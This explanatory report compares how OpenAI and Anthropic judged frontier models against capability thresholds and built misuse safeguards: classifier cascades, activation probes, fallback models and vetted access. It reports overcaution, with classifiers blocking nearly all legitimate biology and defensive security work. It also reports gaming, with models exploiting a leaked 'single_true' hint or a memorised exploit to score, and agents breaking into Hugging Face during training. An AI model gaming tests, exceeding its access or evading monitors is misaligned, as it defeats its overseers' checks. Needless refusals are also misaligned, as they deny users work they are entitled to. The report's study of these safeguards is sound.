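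One exercise gave evidence against Anthropic's verdict on the threshold. Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI models and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. On every measure, the best team without a plant-disease specialist outscored a team that had one, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. A company can apply some of the safeguards for a threshold without applying all of them. Anthropic kept its verdict, but it also kept the extra restrictions on dual-use biology that it had introduced for Mythos 5.

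### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, and it kept testing while it tightened security.

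It confirmed the Critical finding on 1 September. The benchmarks later showed a wide gap between Astra and the two cheaper GPT-6 models.

| Test | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| OpenAI's internal version, with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in JavaScript engines) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
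| Sandbox Bench (attacking software like that in OpenAI's own systems) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The definition of Critical refers to hardened real-world systems, which benchmarks only approximate. OpenAI's specialists therefore gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, standard research tools, and a goal. Astra could delegate work to up to 64 subagents. The specialists supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas.

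After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The specialists then discovered that they had given it a build without some of the public version's protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating-system test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary user account full control.

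Irregular, the outside security firm, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But it didn't break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This fits awkwardly with a definition that mentions "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI had shown success against one browser and one operating system, and its written account of the cyber tests gives no indicative threshold for Critical. Still, it had good reason to give the successes more weight than the failures, because a working exploit proves the model can do the task at least once, while a failure may only mean it needed more time or better tools.

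OpenAI classified GPT-6 Sol and Luna as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. GPT-6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also been below Critical, and Luna did worse. The Safety Advisory Group decided that it had enough evidence to place both models below the Critical threshold.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Developers had also applied safeguards before reaching a firm conclusion in earlier cases. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule out the need as it had for earlier models. The next month, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it released ChatGPT Agent and treated it as High in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice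 cause severe harm.

One reason is that it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than to show that it has one. Adding safeguards too late can also do more harm than adding them too early. If a company adds them too early, it frustrates legitimate users and may lose some business, but it can relax them later. It can't take back help that a model has already given to an attacker. In Astra's case, the Critical threshold also applied to development. OpenAI took 25 days to reach a firm finding, and if it had waited for that finding before acting, it would have spent those days developing the model under weaker security.

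Precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate work, including defensive security work, more than it ultimately intended. Precaution also makes the classifications less informative, because "treated as High" can describe a model that clearly has the ability or one in which the company hasn't been able to rule it out, and outsiders often can't tell which. Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to find out. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if it has already applied the necessary protections.

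### How the tests themselves fail

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI has retired its capture-the-flag puzzles and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests it used to assess GPT-5.3-Codex seven months before Astra. It may also retire the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a threshold, but not by how much. Astra got its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

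Some of that perfect score may reflect memory. ExploitBench uses old, publicly discussed flaws, so the test may be contaminated, meaning that its material was in the model's training data. In one task, OpenAI gave Astra a flaw from 2023 and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one from 2024 and used it to run its own code, which earns full credit under the benchmark's scoring.

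OpenAI responded by building its internal version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate fell to 31.5%. The drop probably overstates the effect of memorisation, because the two scores are calculated differently. ExploitBench combines the results of five attempts, while the 31.5% must be an average over several attempts, since 31.5% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number. Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during this test, which it couldn't have memorised.

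A test can also reveal clues to its answers. In one biology test, the model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that each set contained exactly one, but the test software included a variable whose name contained "single_true", and some intermediate versions of the model worked out what it meant. OpenAI's staff found this in the models' transcripts and retired the test partly because of it. The released Astra scored 0%. Since a random pick would find the right protein a fifth of the time, that score may reflect how Astra approached the task as much as what it knows about proteins.

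Other tests had unreliable answer keys. OpenAI retired a DNA design test that used another AI model's predictions as the correct answers, because a model could improve its score by copying that model's mistakes. OpenAI also dropped a set of AI research questions after finding that the model couldn't solve some of them under the test conditions. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can evade the checks that companies run on DNA orders, because the grading can reject designs that would work and accept designs that wouldn't.

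Of these faults, contamination and leaked hints make a model look more capable than it is, while refusals and unsolvable questions make it look less capable. OpenAI's new Critical tests in biology avoid some of these problems, since three of the four use unpublished laboratory results. However, OpenAI is still refining the tests and expects to change the methods and the thresholds.

### A threshold that no single test measures

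Anthropic has largely stopped relying on automated tests of AI research ability. Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of its older tests, so Anthropic didn't run them on Mythos 5.1. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic assesses by looking for a sustained doubling of pace.

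On 1 September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 met neither condition. Its staff had used the model extensively and didn't think it was close to replacing them, especially the senior researchers. METR, which tested the model before release, found it impressive at speeding up the training of a small language model but below expert level at open-ended research. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. But it warned that its measures lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

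OpenAI still uses task-based tests for AI self-improvement. In one, Astra fixed about 78% of 41 bugs that came from the company's own experiments and had each taken researchers hours or days to solve. That was below the indicative threshold for High, and OpenAI placed all three GPT-6 models below High in this category. But tests like this examine one model at a time, so they could miss an acceleration that comes from an entire company using several models every day.

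METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the company as a whole. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. The choice of method can therefore determine whether the estimate reaches the threshold of 2.

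Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it had met the threshold, a finding that rested partly on models it had not yet built. Its policy allows for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) paraphrases the rule as applying if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. OpenAI's statement of 7 August was about an existing model that its staff could keep testing, whereas Anthropic's finding is partly a forecast. A forecast gives the company more time to prepare, but outsiders can't test it as they can test a model.

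Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the company had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the review, argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on the evidence available.

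In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. METR had much better evidence for its November assessment, but says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outside readers therefore have little way to check whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in the summer or only expected to in November.

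## Threat models, blocking rules and real-time misuse classifiers

Once a company has found that a model is High or Critical in some area, its engineers still have to decide which requests to block. A novice trying to make a known pathogen could ask thousands of different questions, most of which students, doctors and vaccine researchers also ask. Developers therefore start by working out who could misuse the model and how. They then write rules for sorting requests and use them to train both the model and separate misuse classifiers, which judge whether a conversation concerns prohibited help.

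### Who could misuse the model, and how

For each kind of attacker, from lone individuals to state programmes, OpenAI asks what currently stops them from making a biological weapon and whether the model would remove that obstacle. At the High level, the attacker is a novice whose main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill. OpenAI expects such a person to probe persistently, asking many questions about work that also has legitimate uses. It is less worried about a single dangerous answer, because the attacker would probably need repeated troubleshooting tailored to their failed experiments.

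If misuse takes more than one answer, OpenAI's safeguards only have to make a long series of answers slow and risky to collect, not stop every one. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to create "meaningful friction" for ordinary users. This argument would weaken if a future model could foresee most of the problems a user would face and address them in a single long answer.

OpenAI has developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It used them to map the stages of making a weapon, and it uses that map to test its safeguards. It keeps the details private because they could help attackers, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. It is also preparing four scenarios for the Critical level, in which an expert pursues a new pathogen, and held a two-day workshop on them with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. At that level,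 conceiving and designing a new agent also become bottlenecks.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI considers three catastrophes that Astra could contribute to: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It then asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need. A single answer can matter much more in cybersecurity than in biology, since a working exploit for common software can be used as soon as the model writes it. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI also looks at whole campaigns, which an attacker can spread over several sessions, accounts and products. Its threat model includes attacks that Astra might start without any malicious user, which require a different kind of monitoring.

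Anthropic's classifiers had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic extended them to most of biology and chemistry because its models had become better at real scientific tasks and it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research. A novice copying a known weapon needs help with a fairly short list of agents and methods, while a skilled team designing something new asks questions that resemble ordinary research. Anthropic warns in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that such teams also know how to hide their purpose.

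### Sorting the requests

OpenAI reserves Astra's higher-risk dual-use help for vetted users, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. In cybersecurity, this includes using AI agents to search for software flaws at large scale and developing exploits that chain several flaws together. In biology, it includes troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus and improving a method for growing a toxin.

Anthropic has published more detailed rules for cybersecurity. Fable 5's classifiers sort requests into four categories, largely by how much an answer would help attackers compared with defenders.

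| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, security assessments of industrial controls | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
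| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do serious harm and are common in real attacks. High-risk dual use is a harder category. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, need this kind of help, but a classifier with access only to the conversation can't verify who is asking or whether the system's owner has agreed. Anthropic therefore blocks the whole category for the general public until it can better limit access to people it trusts.

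The boundary between the two dual-use categories depends partly on other companies' models. Anthropic puts a search for software flaws in the high-risk category if it would turn up flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. The same request can therefore drop out of the high-risk category when a competitor releases a stronger model. This makes sense if the aim is to limit what Fable adds to an attacker's existing tools, but the rule is hard to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has looked.

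For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic adopted a simpler test. Anyone may use the model to find flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which are what users usually receive. Defenders normally have the source code of their own products, while attackers often don't. The rule also blocks researchers who have legitimate reasons to examine compiled programs.

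Few distinctions in biology are this clear. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Researchers developed it by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A rule against producing dangerous substances would prohibit both kinds of work.

A developer can also deliberately block more than its rules prohibit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Blocking these requests stops more of the harmful ones that look slightly more innocent than they are. Someone who gets just past the classifier may also reach only material that Anthropic didn't consider dangerous. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it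 would frustrate legitimate users.

### Training the model to refuse

The first use of these rules is to train the model itself. For biology, OpenAI trains Astra on real conversations, invented ones, and partly invented ones that start from its threat scenarios. The aim is usually a "safe completion", in which the model helps as much as it can but leaves out the dangerous part. OpenAI then switches the classifiers off and tests the model on prompts it kept out of training.

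| Type of biology request | Score | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Safe response | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| Dual use | Safe response | 0.926 | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| Benign | Not refused | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.978 |

If the scores are shares of responses, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 57 per 1,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 2 per 1,000 with Astra. Unsafe responses to dual-use requests fell by about two-thirds, but unnecessary refusals doubled from 11 to 22 per 1,000. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, and it is small compared with the gain in safety. However, most people who ask about biology have harmless reasons, so even a small increase can affect many of them.

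SecureBio found a similar trade-off when it tested Astra with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%. The refusal figure is much lower than OpenAI's own scores, even though SecureBio also counted answers that gave no substantive help as refusals. One likely reason is that the two organisations chose different requests and had different rules for what should be refused, so each score has to be interpreted in light of those rules.

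Cybersecurity needs another kind of training, because an agent can do harm through the commands it runs as well as through what it writes. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has been adding simulated environments in which the model must act safely throughout a task. It builds the newer ones from records of real cybersecurity work, so they are much more realistic than the earlier, fully invented environments.

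OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use help Astra would normally give. In biology, it covers a wider set of dual-use prompts, and Astra scores 0.977 for safe responses under it. This score isn't comparable with the 0.998 for severe requests, because the stricter boundary counts more responses as unsafe. With two boundaries, OpenAI can withhold borderline help from a suspicious account without withholding it from everyone. The benefit depends on choosing the right accounts, since a security researcher whose normal work looks suspicious will get the stricter boundary.

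Jailbreaks can bypass refusal training, so developers add classifiers as a separate barrier. OpenAI trains its refusals and its biology classifiers separately so that they are less likely to fail on the same requests.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful conversations are so rare that even a well-built classifier with a tiny error rate on harmless conversations can flag far more harmless conversations than harmful ones.

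Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a model and that 1,000 of them are harmful. (These numbers are only for illustration.) A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of the harmful ones. If its false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, is 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless ones. Its precision is

950 / (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%,

so about 99 out of every 100 flags are wrong. Banning every flagged user would mean banning about 105 innocent people for each guilty one.

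Suppose a second, more thorough classifier checks everything the first one flagged. It also has 95% recall, and it wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags.

| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 950 | about 100,000 | about 1% | 95% |
| Both stages | about 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% | about 90% |

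The second stage removes 99% of the false flags but misses about 50 harmful conversations that the first stage had flagged. It processes only about 101,000 conversations instead of 100 million, so the developer can use a much slower and more expensive model.

The 47% figure assumes that the two stages' errors are independent, meaning that the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless conversation because the first one did. In practice, the same features may trigger false flags in both. If both tend to flag conversations that name a dangerous virus, for example, the second stage might confirm 10% of the first stage's false flags instead of 1%. That would leave 10,000 harmless conversations flagged and a precision of about 8%. If the second stage confirmed all the false flags, precision would stay at about 1%.

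Shared mistakes about harmful conversations matter less in this arrangement, because a conversation that the first stage misses never reaches the second. With these numbers, overall recall stays between 90% and 95% whether or not the two stages' misses overlap.

A classifier's precision on a test set is a poor guide to its precision in use. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, had low precision when tested on deliberately difficult examples. In ordinary traffic, harmful conversations are much rarer, which lowers precision, but most harmless ones are much easier to recognise, which raises it.

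### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

For Astra, OpenAI keeps the two-tier design it used for GPT-5.3-Codex and applies it to both biology and cybersecurity. The first tier consists of fast topic classifiers, and the second is a reasoning model. Some of the topic classifiers are updated versions of those used for GPT-5.5 and earlier models. Others are activation classifiers, which read patterns in the model's internal activity. If any one of the topic classifiers flags content, that content goes to the second tier.

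Detecting a topic is easier than detecting harm, because a topic filter doesn't have to distinguish a student asking about a virus from an attacker. But it sends nearly all of a professional biologist's conversations to the second tier. OpenAI accepts this because a first-tier flag doesn't directly affect the user.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a system that acts while Astra is still writing its answer. If an activation classifier detects a pattern suggesting that harmful content may follow, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the rest of the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm by the classifier therefore only delays the answer. OpenAI first used this system for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, two models of the same generation. It must retrain and retune the classifiers for each model because the same content produces different internal patterns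 in different models.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written set of rules about what a classifier should allow and block. The company uses the rules to generate artificial examples of allowed and blocked content, then trains the classifier on them. When the policy changes, it can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

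The original system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's response. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, it increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. Anthropic first replaced the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and checks the response as the model produces it. This made the system harder to bypass, because some responses look harmless without the question. The new classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to check the output.

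Their second step was a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, whose first layer used little compute to reject the great majority of candidates. In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with more efficient software and newer models, this cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The first classifier still had to read everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

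The third step replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple activation classifier. While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Anthropic only has to learn w and b, because the main model has already computed a while writing its answer. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

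Training such a probe is harder, since each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful conversation may start exactly like a harmless one. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to give that shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens the probe scored highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word wouldn't get a whole answer flagged as harmful.

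When the probe's score passes a cut-off, the final system sends the exchange to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system then combines the two raw scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The probe flagged more harmless science questions than the language-model classifiers did, which is a good reason not to use it alone to block exchanges.

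Cunningham and colleagues compared the cost and refusal rate of all four designs.

| Design | Computing cost, with the older design as 100 | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that began on 1 December 2025. The classifiers ran in the background without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and hired attackers found serious weaknesses in it less often than in any other design.

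The new system's reduction in compute is much more impressive than its reduction in refusals. Its refusal rate is 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older design with newly adjusted cut-offs. It refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. They compare the 0.05% instead with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests a sevenfold improvement.

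When misuse is rare, even a 0.05% refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. At that rate, 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of the 100 million were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer some evidence on whether the stages err independently. They ran different classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had tried to get dangerous information. The scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less closely related than those of two language-model classifiers. This suggests that the probe picks up different signs of harm, which helps explain why combining it with the Haiku classifier works well. However, all of these exchanges were attempted attacks, so they provide little evidence about whether the two raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations, which matters most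 for precision.

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards follow the same pattern. A probe screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a language-model classifier, which helps determine whether to block the exchange. The probe is therefore closer to OpenAI's topic filter than to a detector of harm. To train the classifier, Anthropic collected examples of prohibited exchanges, varied them to resemble the attacks it was most concerned about, and added new attacks from automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks by AI agents because these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

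### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker Claude model can answer it instead. At launch, Opus 4.8 did this for every subject. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Opus 5 now handles flagged requests about biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still handles those about offensive cybersecurity. Both models have their own safeguards and may also refuse. The classifiers also cover attempts to copy Fable's abilities by training another model on its answers, and a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models.

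In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the same block again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything Fable reads, including files and web pages, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about biology or hacking. Developers who use Fable through its API have to set up the switch to the weaker model themselves, or their programs only receive a notice that the model has stopped.

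Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently throughout Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so its results were nearly the same as those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that the public version gives attackers no more help in this area than a model that was already available. This conclusion holds only for requests that the classifiers catch, and it depends on Anthropic keeping a fallback model that is useful but lacks the dangerous ability.

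Outside testers have shown how often the switch can happen in scientific work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the two together scored 93.18%. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered more than a third of all the questions after Fable 5 had refused them. Blocking these questions gave little protection, since a weaker public model could answer them, but the fallback meant that users lost little. Across Vals AI's whole set of tests, which covers many other subjects, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only about 0.2 percentage points.

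### The cost to biologists and security workers

At launch, Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. That is up to 100 times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, although the first figure is a share of sessions and the second a share of individual requests. Much of the difference probably arises because the earlier system looked for help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's rules covered most of biology and chemistry and a large part of cybersecurity. A more accurate classifier would still flag legitimate work, because the rules themselves cover so much of it.

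The blocks are also spread unevenly across users, which the 5% average doesn't show. A novelist might never see one, but a biologist would have met them constantly at launch, when Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5. Some biologists also have to pay for blocked requests, because Anthropic charges when its biology classifiers block a request before Fable answers. Anthropic says this helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for the equivalent blocks in cybersecurity, where its classifiers make more mistakes.

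Astra's standard safeguards hinder security workers most in tasks that involve attacking something, preventing nearly all of the work the model can otherwise do. OpenAI found that under these safeguards, the model completed only 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to check that a flaw is real and decide how urgently to fix it. With the settings for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For exercises in which security staff simulate an attack, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

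OpenAI warns that its safeguards may stop agents in the middle of long tasks, including ones that don't seem related to cybersecurity. One reason is that long tasks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If a system checks an agent 200 times, with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about an 18% chance of interrupting the task at least once. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, but the risk still grows with the length of the task.

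Outside pressure can make the problem worse. In June, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Although this was low-risk work under its own rules, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags ordinary coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

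In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi defends Anthropic's caution by arguing that without strict safeguards the company wouldn't have released Fable 5 to the public at all, and everyone would have been using Opus all the time. This is a good argument for releasing Fable 5 when Anthropic did, but a weaker one for leaving the filters as they were, since the company was able to improve them considerably within two months.

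In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable about laboratory results and symptoms, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't include a miss rate. In September, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5.

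Developers are also starting to consider who is asking. Anthropic uses signals of how trustworthy an account is to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5, and since October it has offered verified security professionals three levels of access. Better rules and more training can help a patient with a question about a blood test, because a weapons maker wouldn't need to ask anything like it, but they do much less for a virologist whose request could also have come from a weapons maker. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

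## Delayed release, vetted access and account enforcement

Developers can better handle hard cases like the virologist's by also controlling who uses a model and when. They may delay its public release, limit its riskier functions to vetted users, or restrict an account whose requests look worse as they accumulate.

### Holding a model back

In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding software flaws to release to everyone. It gave access only to invited cyber defenders and companies behind critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by early June, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

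Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers have a comparable tool. Speed matters even after a flaw is public, because users take time to install the patch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Mythos took only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

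Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. It released a public version, Fable 5, less than three months later.

OpenAI delayed Astra earlier, while still training the model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause included some of Astra's training. On 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out Critical capability, it also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. It held back one large training run until 28 August and released Astra on 3 September. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety.

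Outsiders can't tell how long the slowdown delayed Astra's public release, because the planned release date was unclear when OpenAI announced it was slowing down, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions in stages, first to a small group of testers and then to a wider set of vetted defenders.

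In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced several more delays. He presents them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) as voluntary first steps towards rules he would like governments to adopt. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes his statement that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had found that the classifiers fell short of what more capable models require.

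The pause on releases is separate from the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, although Johnson treats it as part of that delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first large stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The pause on releases concerns misuse by customers and lasts until the classifiers improve.

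The November pause is good evidence that weak safeguards can hold back a company's launches, but weaker evidence that they will next time, because Anthropic chose the standard and decides when its classifiers meet it. Competition also limits how long any company is likely to wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections, the defenders' head start ends even if Anthropic is still waiting.

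A pause on public release doesn't restrict use by the company's staff. Amodei described a separate decision to limit internal use of one frontier model while Anthropic tested it further and strengthened its monitoring.

### One model sold as two products

Withholding a model entirely also denies it to the many people who have no interest in hacking or pathogens. In June, Anthropic addressed this by selling the same model under two names at the same price. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the full set of safeguards, while Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. In sessions where Fable never switched to a weaker model, the two products performed almost identically.

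Anthropic lifts only the safeguards that interfere with a user's work. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those for cybersecurity. The cybersecurity safeguards would still block hacking requests if someone stole a researcher's password.

At first, Anthropic chose the Mythos users itself, in consultation with the US government. It planned to let more organisations apply, but Dianne Penn, who runs product management for its research teams, told Axios at launch that there was no clear timeline for this. Anthropic introduced the three levels of access for verified security professionals in October.

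The split release relies on classifiers in a way that a full delay doesn't. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, most attackers couldn't try to jailbreak it. Fable gives everyone access to the same underlying model, so anyone who gets past its cybersecurity classifiers can use Mythos's cybersecurity capabilities. This helps explain why Anthropic stopped general releases in November when it found the classifiers inadequate for its next models.

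### What OpenAI unlocks for vetted users

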